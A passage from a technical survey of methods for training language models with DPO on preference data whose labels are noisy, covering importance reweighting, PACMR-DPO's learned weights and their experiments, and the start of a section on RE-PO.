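Qu and colleagues give one explicit solution for the noise model with two flip rates, ε0 for labels that should favour a and ε1 for labels that should favour b. Let s = logit(η) be the clean margin, and choose a constant ρ0 between 0 and the smaller of 1 − ε0 and 1 − ε1. The weights are

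g+ = ρ0·e^s / (ε1 + (1 − ε0)·e^s)

g− = ρ0 / (ε0·e^s + 1 − ε1)

They write both weights as outputs of a sigmoid, because they later train a small network to produce weights in that form. The result looks more complicated than it is. Since e^s = η/(1 − η), multiplying the top and bottom of each fraction by 1 − η gives

g+ = ρ0·η / (ε1(1 − η) + (1 − ε0)η) = ρ0 · η/q

g− = ρ0·(1 − η) / (ε0·η + (1 − ε1)(1 − η)) = ρ0 · (1 − η)/(1 − q)

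The denominators are the probabilities of a label for a and for b in the noisy data, so apart from the constant, each weight is the probability of a label in clean data divided by its probability in noisy data. The limit on ρ0 keeps both weights below 1, because η/q can be as large as 1/(1 − ε0) and (1 − η)/(1 − q) as large as 1/(1 − ε1).

Statisticians call such a ratio an importance weight. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, proposed it for binary classification with two flip rates. If P is the noisy probability of the recorded label, their weight is

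(P − rate at which the other label flips into this one) / ((1 − ε0 − ε1)·P)

For a label favouring a, the weight is (q − ε1)/((1 − ε0 − ε1)·q). Solving the flip formula q = ε1 + (1 − ε0 − ε1)η for η shows that this equals η/q. For a label favouring b, 1 − q replaces q and ε0 replaces ε1, so the weight is (1 − η)/(1 − q). The weights of Qu and colleagues are therefore those of Liu and Tao times a constant. Qu and colleagues don't cite the older paper, and neither paper states this relation, which rests on the substitution above.

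The older derivation also proves something stronger than the ratio condition. With ρ0 = 1, the average weighted loss over noisy labels is

q · (η/q) · (loss for a) + (1 − q) · ((1 − η)/(1 − q)) · (loss for b)

The noisy probabilities cancel and leave the clean loss at every margin, not only at the minimum. This step doesn't depend on the logistic form of the loss, so the same weights work for any loss on binary labels, as Liu and Tao emphasize. The previous section showed that robust DPO's constants are the only ones that make the loss unbiased, but that result doesn't apply to importance weights because they change with η.

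In the running example, the weights are 0.9/0.74 = 1.22 for a and 0.1/0.26 = 0.38 for b, a ratio of 3.16. Out of 100 noisy labels, the 74 for a count as 90 and the 26 for b count as 10, which is the split that clean labels would have. At a margin of 2.20, each label for a has a gradient weight of 1.22 × 0.10 = 0.12 and each label for b has 0.38 × 0.90 = 0.35. The gradient weights total 9 on each side, as they do with 100 clean labels, so the margin stays at 2.20.

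The weights cancel the noise without identifying which labels are wrong. Of the 26 labels for b, 18 are flips and 8 are the real opinions of people who prefer b, but all 26 get the same weight. When the two flip rates are equal, a label's weight is the probability that it is correct, divided by 1 − ε. For a label favouring b, this is (8/26)/0.8 ≈ 0.38.

The labels alone aren't enough to separate the 18 flips from the 8 opinions. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) consider someone who sees one label, knows the true margin u exactly and thinks a flip is as likely as not. That person's best possible guess about whether the label was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|u|), which is 10% at a margin of 2.20 and 40% at a margin of 0.41, where people split 60 to 40.

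### From clean labels to pure noise

The table follows a pair with η = 0.9 as the flip rate rises, with equal rates in both directions and ρ0 = 1.

| Flip rate ε | Observed share q | Weight, label for a | Weight, label for b | Ratio | Margin from plain DPO | Margin added by the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 1.98 | 1.52 | 0.68 |
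| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.22 | 0.38 | 3.16 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 1.36 | 0.29 | 4.64 | 0.66 | 1.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 1.55 | 0.24 | 6.52 | 0.32 | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 9.00 | 0 | 2.20 |

Without noise, q equals η and both weights equal ρ0 on every pair. This constant rescales the gradient without moving the optimum, so setting ρ0 = 0.5 has the same effect as halving the learning rate. Optimizers such as Adam normalize the size of their updates, which mostly removes this effect.

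At a flip rate of 0.5, the labels are random, but the formula still gives weights that lead to the correct margin. The whole margin then comes from the weights, and anyone who could calculate them would not need the labels. At this flip rate, η cannot be calculated from the labels. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) note that when the two flip rates add up to 1, the observed share is ε1 whatever people really prefer, so they require the rates to sum to less than 1 for every example.

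The correction matters most when the noise rates are unequal, because unequal rates can reverse a preference. In the earlier example with η = 0.6, ε0 = 0.3 and ε1 = 0.1, plain DPO ends at a margin of −0.16 and favours the less popular response. The importance weights are 0.6/0.46 = 1.30 for a and 0.4/0.54 = 0.74 for b. The logarithm of their ratio is 0.57, and adding it to −0.16 restores the margin to +0.41.

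### Why the flip rates are not enough

Knowing both flip rates exactly is not enough to calculate these weights. The next table keeps the flip rate at 0.2 in both directions and varies η.

| Clean preference η | Observed share q | Weight, label for a | Weight, label for b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.07 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 1.62 |
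| 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.22 | 0.38 | 3.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 25.7 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0 | infinite |

If people split evenly, flips in the two directions balance out and the labels need no correction. If everyone prefers a, any label for b must be a mistake. It gets a weight of 0, so it is filtered out, and the weight of 1.25 on the remaining labels makes up for those lost to flips. (Qu and colleagues require η to be strictly between 0 and 1, so for them this case is only a limit.) The correction for a given flip rate therefore ranges from none to removing all of one side's labels, depending on how divided people are. Filtering is exact only for unanimous pairs. On a pair with η = 0.75, deleting every label for b would ignore the preferences of a quarter of the people.

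Fixed positive weights can't reproduce this range, because they add the same amount to every margin, but they can restore the correct order of the responses. According to Liu and Tao, the 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues contained a second method, which uses a fixed cost for each class. In the notation here, the ratio of the weights is (1 + ε0 − ε1)/(1 − ε0 + ε1), which is 1.5 for ε0 = 0.3 and ε1 = 0.1. On the reversed pair with η = 0.6, this moves the margin from −0.16 to +0.25, which has the right sign but is short of 0.41. With equal rates, the ratio is 1 and the method changes nothing.

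A classifier that only has to choose the more popular answer needs only the order of the two answers, which equal flip rates preserve. Menon and colleagues show that anything finer requires the flip rate itself. To tell whether η exceeds a threshold t other than one half, one must compare q with t + ε(1 − 2t), which depends on ε. For example, at a flip rate of 0.2, 80% support shows up as 68% of the labels. DPO has to fit the strength of each preference, so it needs the flip rate whenever η is not 0.5.

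η is needed partly because of DPO's loss. Menon and colleagues prove that when a loss's penalties for the two labels add up to a constant, weighting each pair by 1/(1 − 2ε), which depends only on the flip rate, recovers the clean loss up to a constant. DPO's two penalties add up to 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 2.41 at a margin of 2.20, so the result doesn't apply. Switching to a loss whose penalties do add up to a constant would lose information, because its minimum depends only on which response the majority prefers.

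Robust DPO needs only the flip rates, because it subtracts part of the loss for the reversed label. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives the same kind of correction for two rates. Robust DPO and importance weighting differ in how much each label's pull on the margin varies. At the clean optimum of the running example, the standard deviation of that pull is 0.73 for robust DPO, 0.21 for noisy labels with importance weights, and 0.30 for clean labels. The pull can vary less with weighted noisy labels than with clean ones only because the weights already contain information about the correct preferences. In practice, η has to be estimated, and the label noise adds error to that estimate.

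### Estimating the weights in two stages

The formula suggests a practical procedure.

1. Fit a model to the noisy labels as they are. Plain DPO does this, and its sigmoid(u) serves as an estimate of q for each pair.
2. Calculate η = (q − ε1)/(1 − ε0 − ε1), which Menon and colleagues show is valid even when the flip rates differ from pair to pair. Replace results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1.
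3. Go back to the reference model and train again, multiplying the loss by η/q for each label favouring a and by (1 − η)/(1 − q) for each label favouring b.

If q is correct, step 2 solves the same equation as robust DPO, so a wrong flip rate leads to the same wrong margin in both. If an overestimate sends that margin to infinity, the minority's labels get a weight of 0. But the weights are never negative, so the loss can't fall below zero and the gradient approaches zero. Nonnegative weights also keep a convex loss convex, which is Liu and Tao's reason for preferring them. That matters less for DPO, where the robust loss is also convex in the margin.

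Small errors in q can change the result of retraining substantially. If the first model estimates q as 0.78 when the true value is 0.74, the estimate of η becomes 0.97, the ratio of the weights rises to 8.2, and retraining ends at a margin of 3.15. If it estimates q as 0.70, retraining ends at a margin of 1.81. If the estimate is 0.80 or above, the second stage discards every label for b.

Liu and Tao tested three ways of estimating q. The simplest fits a logistic classifier to the noisy labels, which is what DPO does with its margin. It did not perform well, and they left its results out of the paper. They say this is because a logistic model of the wrong form can't match the true probabilities, and they favour estimating density ratios instead. A language model is much more flexible than the classifiers of 2014, so it is more likely to fail by memorizing the labels. If the first model assigns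 a probability near 1 to every recorded label, step 2 sets the clean probability of each recorded label to 1, every weight is near 1, and the second stage repeats plain DPO.

One guard against this is to split the data into parts and estimate q for each pair with a model trained without the part that contains it. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses such a split to estimate the flip rate. It fits a reward to four parts of the comparisons, freezes it and estimates the rate on the rest, because an estimate from the training comparisons comes out too low. The rate is identifiable only below one half, because a flip rate of 0.8 with every preference reversed would produce the same labels as a rate of 0.2.

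Liu and Tao give another way to estimate the flip rates. On any pair, the share of labels for b is at least ε0, because some of those who prefer a have their labels flipped. If the data contain a pair on which everyone prefers a, the share on that pair is exactly ε0, so the smallest share across all pairs gives the rate. The smallest share of labels for a gives ε1 in the same way. The assumption that such unanimous pairs exist is one of those that can separate flips from honest disagreement, and it is plausible for preference data that include some very bad responses. It doesn't have to hold exactly. If the most one-sided pairs have η = 0.98 and the true rate is 0.2, the estimate is 0.212, and the margin of the running example becomes 2.40 instead of 2.20. A larger problem is that the smallest of thousands of uncertain estimates will usually be too small. Pan and colleagues warn that methods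 relying on estimated flip rates can be brittle in reward modelling, where the inputs are complex and the rates are hard to identify accurately.

Retraining with weights is also not the only use for an estimate of η. The second model could train directly on the clean loss, with η and 1 − η as soft labels, and ignore the recorded labels. The weighted loss has the same average but varies more. A single stage can suffice, too. For equal flip rates, the exact loss for noisy data from the previous section has the gradient weight

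(1 − p) · (1 − 2ε) · p / (ε + (1 − 2ε)p)

The first factor is DPO's gradient weight and the second is a constant. The remaining fraction is an importance weight that uses the model's current probability p in place of the label's clean probability. Before training, p is 0.5 and the fraction is 1 for every label. The two labels' weights diverge as the model learns, and at the clean optimum their ratio is 3.16, as the running example requires.

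Qu and colleagues state that nobody can implement the oracle weights directly, so their method learns approximate weights through a second level of optimization.

### What the derivation assumes

The ratio condition relies on the idealized assumptions that training can set each pair's margin without affecting any other pair's, and that every pair has enough labels for their shares to equal q and 1 − q.

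Real networks share parameters across pairs, so the absolute size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Suppose a model must give the same margin to two equally common pairs, one with η = 0.9 and one with η = 0.5, and the flip rate is 0.2. Clean training would fit the average preference of 0.7, a margin of 0.85, and importance weights give the same result. Now suppose the weight on labels for b is 1 for both pairs, and the weight on labels for a is 3.16 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Both pairs still satisfy the ratio condition, but the shared margin rises to 1.32 because the first pair counts for more in the loss. Only a common constant ρ0 across all pairs guarantees the same optimum as clean training for a model of any form. The proof by Qu and colleagues doesn't need this restriction because it treats each pair separately.

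The assumption of plentiful labels is harder to drop. According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), preference datasets often have one label per pair, or at most a few, while the model has billions of parameters. When a network memorizes such a label, no finite margin is optimal. Multiplying the loss by a positive weight doesn't change that, and neither does β, which only affects how fast the margin grows. For an isolated pair with a wrong label, a weight of 0.38 makes the model take about 2.6 times as many steps to reach any given margin.

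Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that across a range of networks and datasets, importance weights affected the model early in training, but the effect faded over successive epochs when the network could separate the training data. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and batch normalization restored part of the effect, but dropout did not. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarizes later work with similar findings, including that loss weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

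Byrd and Lipton studied classifiers rather than language models trained on preferences, and DPO runs are often short. Qu and colleagues train for one epoch, and Byrd and Lipton found that weights still matter that early in training. During that epoch, the network has to predict most labels from similar pairs, and the labels on those pairs together act somewhat like the repeated labels in the derivation. Training for several more epochs on the same pairs would gradually undo the correction, even if every weight were exactly right.

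## Weights learned by a second optimization: PACMR-DPO

Qu and colleagues' method, PACMR-DPO, learns an approximation to the exact weights while it trains the language model. One optimization fits the model to the weighted labels, and another adjusts the weights so that the resulting model does better on a separate loss, the outer objective. If the outer objective uses clean labels, the best weights provably cancel the noise exactly. PACMR-DPO has no clean labels and uses the model's own predictions instead, so the proof does not apply to it.

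### Meta-Weight-Net

The two-level scheme comes from image classification, where weighting rules had long contradicted each other. Methods such as focal loss give more weight to examples with a large training loss because they may be hard, while methods such as self-paced learning give them less because their labels may be wrong. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a small neural network to turn an example's loss into a weight between 0 and 1. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units, which is enough to reproduce many of the hand-designed rules, according to *CMW-Net* (2022), a class-aware successor.

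To train this network, Shu and colleagues used a small set of examples with clean labels, balanced across the classes. Ideally, one would train a full classifier for every candidate setting of the weighting network and keep the setting whose classifier has the lowest loss on the clean set. That would take far too long, so they approximate it with three steps on each batch:

1. Take a trial step with the classifier, using the current weights.
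2. Measure the trial classifier's loss on a batch of clean examples, and adjust the weighting network in the direction that would have made this loss lower.
3. Go back to the classifier as it was before the trial step, recompute the weights and take the real step.

The adjustment in step 2 tends to raise a training example's weight if its gradient points the same way as the average gradient on the clean batch, because a step on that example then also lowers the clean loss. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the weight tends to fall. Shu and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the procedure approaches a critical point of both losses, though this may not be the best one.

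They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes, after giving some training images random labels. The clean set had 1,000 images. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and noise rate | Plain training | Plain training, then fine-tuning on the clean images | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0% | 95.6% | 95.7% | 94.5% |
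| CIFAR-10, 40% | 68.1% | 80.5% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 53.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 0% | 80.0% | 80.9% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 51.1% | 52.5% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 30.9% | 38.2% | 58.8% |

On noisy data, using the clean images to learn weights worked far better than fine-tuning on them. Without noise, the method lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A second experiment moved labels only between similar classes, which is more like flipping a preference between two responses. At a 40% noise rate, Meta-Weight-Net came second on both datasets to GLC, which uses the clean images to correct the loss itself, similar to robust DPO.

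### The recovery theorem

Qu and colleagues work out what the two-level scheme could achieve for DPO in the best case. The inner problem is weighted DPO on noisy labels, and its solution for each pair is the weighted optimum from the previous section, u = logit(q) + log(g+/g−). The outer objective is the expected DPO loss under clean preferences, evaluated at that margin, and its only minimum is at u = logit(η). The inner solution can reach this minimum because g+/g− can be any positive number. The best weights therefore satisfy the ratio condition and produce the same model that DPO would have produced from clean labels.

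The proof keeps the idealized assumptions of the previous section and also assumes that the outer objective has the clean preference probability for every pair in the training data. A developer with enough clean labels for that could train on them directly and ignore the noisy ones. Qu and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as an idealized statement about what can be recovered. In practice, one would hope to fit a weighting function with few parameters using a few clean labels, and then apply it to other pairs. The theorem doesn't show that this works, or that alternating trial steps with real ones finds the best weights.

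### The weighting function

PACMR-DPO multiplies each pair's loss by

weight = sigmoid(k·m + c)

where a network with two small hidden layers supplies the slope k and the offset c. (Qu and colleagues call them a and b, letters that stand for the responses here.) The network has two inputs. One is the observed margin m. The other is the sum of the two implicit rewards, β log(π(a)/π0(a)) + β log(π(b)/π0(b)). Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of the margin and leaves the sum unchanged, so the margin shows whether the model agrees with the label, while the sum lets k and c vary from pair to pair. The loss that Meta-Weight-Net takes as input would add nothing, because the DPO loss is itself a function of m.

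For a single flip rate, the correct values of k and c follow from the importance weights. Up to a constant, the weight of a label is then the probability that the label is correct. For a label favouring a, the odds that it is correct are (1 − ε)η to ε(1 − η). Taking logarithms and using the model's margin in place of logit(η) gives

weight = sigmoid(m + log((1 − ε)/ε))

The slope is therefore 1, and the offset depends only on the flip rate. The offset is 1.39 at a flip rate of 0.2, 0.85 at 0.3 and 0.41 at 0.4. With these values, weighted training follows the gradient of the exact loss for noisy data, apart from a constant factor, and ends at the clean margin.

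Qu and colleagues don't state this result, but it helps interpret their experiments. They flipped labels at the same rate for all pairs, so the network had only one number to learn, and there was no variation in the added noise for the sum of the rewards to explain. They observed that the learned functions had similar shapes on two tasks when the flip rates matched, as the formula predicts.

The same formula implies that, with a slope of 1, an offset that is too small acts like an overestimated flip rate in robust DPO. In the running example (η = 0.9, ε = 0.2), any offset of 1.05 or less sends the margin to infinity. PACMR-DPO starts from a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, which would be correct if half of all labels were wrong.

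The network also cannot represent the general two-rate correction that motivated it. A pair with u = 1 and a label for a has an observed margin of 1, and so does a pair with u = −1 and a label for b. If their reward sums are also equal, the network gives both labels the same weight, even if mistaken labels for a are much more common than mistaken labels for b. This restriction is serious because unequal rates are the case in which noise can reverse a preference.

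### Training without clean labels

PACMR-DPO gets its outer objective from an assumption about prompts: rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should not change which response is better. The PAC in the name stands for prompt augmentation consistency. To reword a prompt, Qu and colleagues translate it from English into Chinese and back, and they leave the two responses as they are. Training then repeats these steps:

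1. Compute the weights for a batch of training pairs and take a trial step with the language model.
2. Draw another batch from the training data, ignore its labels, and compute the trial model's margin on each pair with the original prompt.
3. Where sigmoid(u) is at least 0.6, record a as preferred. Where it is at most 0.4, record b. Leave out the pairs in between.
4. Treat these pseudo-labels as true and compute the DPO loss on the same pairs with the reworded prompts. This is the outer objective.
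5. Compare the gradient of each training pair with the gradient of the outer objective, and adjust the weighting network to favour pairs whose gradients agree with it.
6. Return to the model before the trial step, recompute the weights and take the real step.

PACMR-DPO updates the weighting network only once every ten training steps of the language model. The outer gradient doesn't pass through the pseudo-labels, so training cannot lower the outer loss by changing them directly.

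Step 5 would normally require a great deal of memory, because differentiating through the trial step means keeping its whole computation. Qu and colleagues avoid this with a finite difference. Let θ be the trainable parameters and d the gradient of the outer objective. The agreement score of a training pair is approximately

[loss at θ + h·d − loss at θ − h·d] / (2h)

with a small step h, which they set to 0.003. If a pair's loss is 0.5012 after a small move along d and 0.5000 after the opposite move, its score is 0.0012/0.006 = 0.2. The score is positive because the direction that makes the outer loss worse also makes this pair's loss worse. Lowering one tends to lower the other, and the update pushes the pair's weight up.

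The approximation requires only two extra evaluations of the batch's losses. Qu and colleagues reduce the computing requirements further with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original parameters fixed, so the method perturbs only those matrices. They ran the experiments on four graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each.

### How good the pseudo-labels are

To check the rewording, Qu and colleagues compared the predictions of a model trained with plain DPO, without added label flips, on original and translated prompts. They also compared the pseudo-labels with the original labels of the two datasets, TL;DR and HH-RLHF (HH in the tables).

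| Task | Confidence threshold | Pairs kept | Pseudo-labels that match the dataset | Same preference after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.55 | 85.3% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| TL;DR | 0.60 | 70.9% | 82.7% | 94.1% |
| TL;DR | 0.70 | 45.2% | 88.1% | 97.8% |
| HH | 0.55 | 76.7% | 71.5% | 94.6% |
| HH | 0.60 | 56.3% | 75.6% | 97.2% |
| HH | 0.70 | 27.7% | 83.6% | 98.5% |

At the threshold of 0.60, nearly a quarter of the HH pseudo-labels contradict the dataset. Some of these conflicts will come from errors in the dataset, but the figure was measured with a model trained without added label flips, while the pseudo-labels in an actual run come from a model trained with them.

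Translation also changes the predictions very little, moving the model's probability for a by an average of 0.08 on TL;DR and 0.05 on HH. Qu and colleagues reasonably take the high agreement as evidence that the rewording preserves the preference. The agreement also means that the model passes the consistency test on almost every pair before the weights change, so the outer objective mostly rewards greater confidence in preferences the model already has.

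### Where practice leaves the theorem

Suppose a pair in the running example has many clean labels, one in ten of which favours b. With those labels, the loss rises once the margin exceeds 2.20. PACMR-DPO replaces them with the model's own preference, which is always for a once sigmoid(u) passes 0.6. The outer loss on that pair then keeps falling as the margin grows and has no finite minimum. In effect, the outer objective treats every confident preference as unanimous. Sharing parameters between pairs and making only one pass over the data limit the margin's growth in practice, but the objective itself does not stop it at logit(η).

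The pseudo-labels can also repeat the errors that the weights should correct. In the earlier example of a reversed preference, the noisy optimum is a probability of 0.46 for the response that most people prefer, so the confidence filter discards the pair. But a stronger reversal passes the filter. With η = 0.55, ε0 = 0.4 and ε1 = 0.05, the observed share is 0.35, and a model trained on those labels would label the less popular response as preferred with high confidence on both versions of the prompt.

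Neither the noisy labels nor reworded prompts can separate disagreement from error. A model that has learned to favour a over b will usually still favour a when the prompt is translated, whether the labels for b were mistakes or sincere opinions. Training for consistency amounts to assuming that the majority label is correct.

Even so, the majority is often right, and a model that follows it more firmly may well produce better responses. But better responses would not show that the method recovers the clean optimum.

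### The experiments

Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, for one epoch on each dataset. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses at random in 20, 30 or 40% of training pairs and used the same swaps for every method. Each trained model then answered 800 test prompts, and GPT-5.1 compared each answer with the answer from a model trained with plain DPO. They ran each comparison with the answers in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties.

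The tables give the win rate and then the win-score, which is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses. A win-score of 1 means parity with plain DPO. Dr. DPO, one of the baselines, is a loss function that reduces the influence of high-loss pairs.

| TL;DR | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 14.1%, 0.781 | 11.1%, 0.756 | 11.0%, 0.853 |
| IPO | 10.0%, 0.585 | 12.5%, 0.715 | 11.3%, 0.869 |
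| Robust DPO | 45.4%, 1.329 | 53.6%, 1.414 | 52.4%, 1.411 |
| Dr. DPO | 55.4%, 1.444 | 60.9%, 1.518 | 49.6%, 1.365 |
| PACMR-DPO | 61.6%, 1.476 | 61.1%, 1.526 | 61.1%, 1.495 |

| HH | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 18.6%, 0.793 | 14.4%, 0.791 | 13.1%, 0.908 |
| IPO | 18.1%, 0.664 | 15.1%, 0.768 | 11.5%, 0.886 |
| Robust DPO | 44.5%, 1.253 | 49.9%, 1.325 | 41.4%, 1.221 |
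| Dr. DPO | 60.5%, 1.401 | 60.6%, 1.440 | 39.9%, 1.236 |
| PACMR-DPO | 65.1%, 1.449 | 74.0%, 1.608 | 40.6%, 1.240 |

PACMR-DPO has the highest win-score in all six settings and clearly beats plain DPO in each, but its lead over the best baseline is less certain. With 800 prompts, chance alone can produce a gap of 0.07 or 0.08 between two win-scores (at the 95% level, treating the comparisons as independent). The lead exceeds that barely on TL;DR at 40% flips (0.08) and clearly on HH at 30% (0.17). In the other four settings it is 0.05 or less. This calculation covers only the choice of prompts. Every run used a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown and could be larger.

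Two of the baselines, conservative and robust DPO, received the true rate of added flips, which a developer would not normally know. But Qu and colleagues trained all methods with the learning rate and β they had chosen for DPO. In IPO's squared loss, β sets the target for the margin, so a value that suits DPO may not suit IPO, which may partly explain IPO's very low scores. For Dr. DPO, they used the default from its own paper.

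Qu and colleagues chose PACMR-DPO's confidence threshold of 0.60 after comparing three values on the same evaluation that they report. With 20% of labels flipped, raising the threshold to 0.70 lowers the win-score on TL;DR from 1.476 to 1.343, below Dr. DPO's 1.444, but raises it on HH from 1.449 to 1.488.

The added flips also come on top of any errors already in the datasets. If 15% of HH labels were already wrong, adding 40% random flips brings the total to 43%, and the remaining signal, 1 − 2ε, is 0.14 instead of 0.20. This may partly explain why every method that beats plain DPO on HH does worse at 40% than at 30%.

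### The learned weights

Because the experimenters chose which labels to flip, they could check the weights those labels received. The table gives the average weights, with their ratio in the last column.

| Task and flips | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 2.16 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1.76 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 1.37 |
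| HH, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 1.39 |
| HH, 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| HH, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.04 |

Flipped labels get less weight in every setting, although the training data doesn't mark which labels are flipped. Even the correct weights don't separate flipped from unflipped labels perfectly, so a modest ratio between the two average weights isn't a failure in itself. For pairs with η = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, the correct weights average 1.13 on unflipped labels and 0.47 on flipped ones, a ratio of 2.42. At η = 0.75 the ratio is only 1.27.

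More troubling, the learned ratio falls on both tasks as noise increases, while the correct ratio rises. Between 20 and 40% flips, the correct ratio goes from 2.42 to 3.84 at η = 0.9 and from 1.27 to 1.53 at η = 0.75, and it rises with the flip rate for any mixture of pairs on which people aren't evenly split. Qu and colleagues attribute the fall in the learned ratio to the greater difficulty of the problem and suggest that one epoch may be too short. The algebra supports the point about difficulty, because flips shrink the model's margins, which the weighting network relies on to tell labels apart. On HH at 40% flips, where the two averages are almost equal, PACMR-DPO does no better than Dr. DPO or robust DPO.

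### What the outer objective contributes

Some of the gain over plain DPO could come from the sigmoid shape of the weight rather than from the second optimization. Qu and colleagues tested this with a fixed weight of sigmoid(m). To see whether pseudo-labels can replace clean ones, they also ran a version with the same weighting network but clean data in the outer objective, using 256 pairs for TL;DR and 512 for HH. They checked those pairs with three language models and reversed a label when all three marked it wrong. The table compares the win-scores.

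| Task and flips | Fixed sigmoid(m) | PACMR-DPO | Learned with clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 1.443 | 1.476 | 1.414 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 1.530 | 1.526 | 1.524 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 1.365 | 1.495 | 1.529 |
| HH, 20% | 1.450 | 1.449 | 1.410 |
| HH, 30% | 1.494 | 1.608 | 1.590 |
| HH, 40% | 1.200 | 1.240 | 1.229 |

In four of the six settings, the fixed weight does about as well as PACMR-DPO. This is surprising because sigmoid(m) is the correct weight only for a flip rate of one half. If each update treats the weight as a constant, each label for a has the same gradient weight as each label for b on a given pair, sigmoid(u) × (1 − sigmoid(u)). With 74 labels for a and 26 for b, the pull towards a is therefore always stronger, and the margin grows indefinitely. The fixed weight's strong scores suggest that models can score well in the judge's comparisons by firmly preferring the majority's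 choice, and that these comparisons do not measure whether the margin is right.

Learning the weights does help on TL;DR at 40% flips, by 0.13, and on HH at 30%, by 0.11. The version with clean pairs improves on the fixed weight by similar amounts in both settings. Since the two versions have different outer objectives, these gains are less likely to come from a lucky run, though all the runs share one seed.

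The largest difference between pseudo-labels and clean pairs is 0.06, which is too small for this experiment to show that either works better. Qu and colleagues conclude that consistency can substitute for clean labels when they are unavailable, but caution that a few hundred pairs may represent the full range of preferences poorly. A more informative baseline would be the fixed weight sigmoid(m + log((1 − ε)/ε)), with ε set to the true flip rate. Robust DPO already received that rate, and the comparison would show how much performance is lost when the network has to learn the offset.

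The theory also predicts that, on clean data, all labels on a pair should get the same weight, which requires a slope of 0 or a very large offset. All reported PACMR-DPO runs used data with added flips, so this prediction is untested. The starting values are far from that solution, and the pseudo-labels provide little training signal to move the network towards it. Qu and colleagues trained plain DPO without flips for their check on translation, but their result tables don't include it as a benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the damage from noise PACMR-DPO repairs.

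### Other inputs to the weighting network

Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself*, use the same alternation of trial steps and outer steps but keep a small set of clean pairs for the outer objective, so their method stays closer to the theorem. Their weighting network also takes different inputs: the DPO loss, the model's uncertainty about each next token, and the difference in perplexity between the two responses. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. They argue that any one of these inputs alone misses some cases. For example, a fluent response with invented facts has low perplexity.

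The PACMR-DPO ablation used Llama-2-7B on the Golden HH dataset with 30% noise. It measured reward accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly.

| Inputs to the weighting network | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 97.1% |
| Perplexity difference only | 95.8% |
| DPO loss only | 88.4% |
| Uncertainty only | 84.7% |

The abstract of *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* calls the combination essential, which is a strong claim given a gain of 1.3 points over perplexity alone. The gap between perplexity and loss is larger and more interesting. Before training, the DPO loss is log 2 on every pair, and it becomes informative only through training on the noisy labels. The perplexity difference is informative from the start because it reflects what the model learned before it had any preference data. It can therefore provide evidence about a label without relying on other, equally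 noisy labels.

It is unclear how far this carries over to other data. An accuracy of 97% suggests that the better response in Golden HH is unusually easy to recognize. On ordinary HH-RLHF, the DPO model that Song and colleagues audited ranked the recorded choice first on only 71% of the clean records. Li and colleagues also report consistent gains on WebGPT and Chatbot Arena, whose noise comes from real human disagreement. Unlike Qu and colleagues, they include training data with no added noise, and report that the combined version did best at every noise level from 0 to 40%. But reward accuracy depends only on the order of the responses, so these results can't show whether the weights restore the right margins.

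*Learning temporally-aware sample weights for preference optimization* (Li, Zhou and Zhao, ACL Findings, 2026) takes time into account, as its title indicates. There is good reason to change a weight during training if it depends on the model's margins. At the start, every margin is 0 and the confidence filter of PACMR-DPO rejects every pair, so its weighting network has no pairs to learn from until some margins reach 0.41. The model takes its first training steps before then, with the noisy pairs unweighted.

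## Weights from the inferred reliability of each label: RE-PO

If all pairs share one flip rate ε, the weight that PACMR-DPO's network has to learn is sigmoid(m + log((1 − ε)/ε)). *RE-PO* (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates this weight directly and estimates the flip rate during training. It treats the correctness of each label as a hidden variable and gives every annotator a reliability r, the probability that their label is correct. The method needs no clean labels and no second optimization. But it must learn both the preferences and the reliabilities from the same noisy labels, and its supporting theorem doesn't show that this is possible.

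### Expectation-maximization

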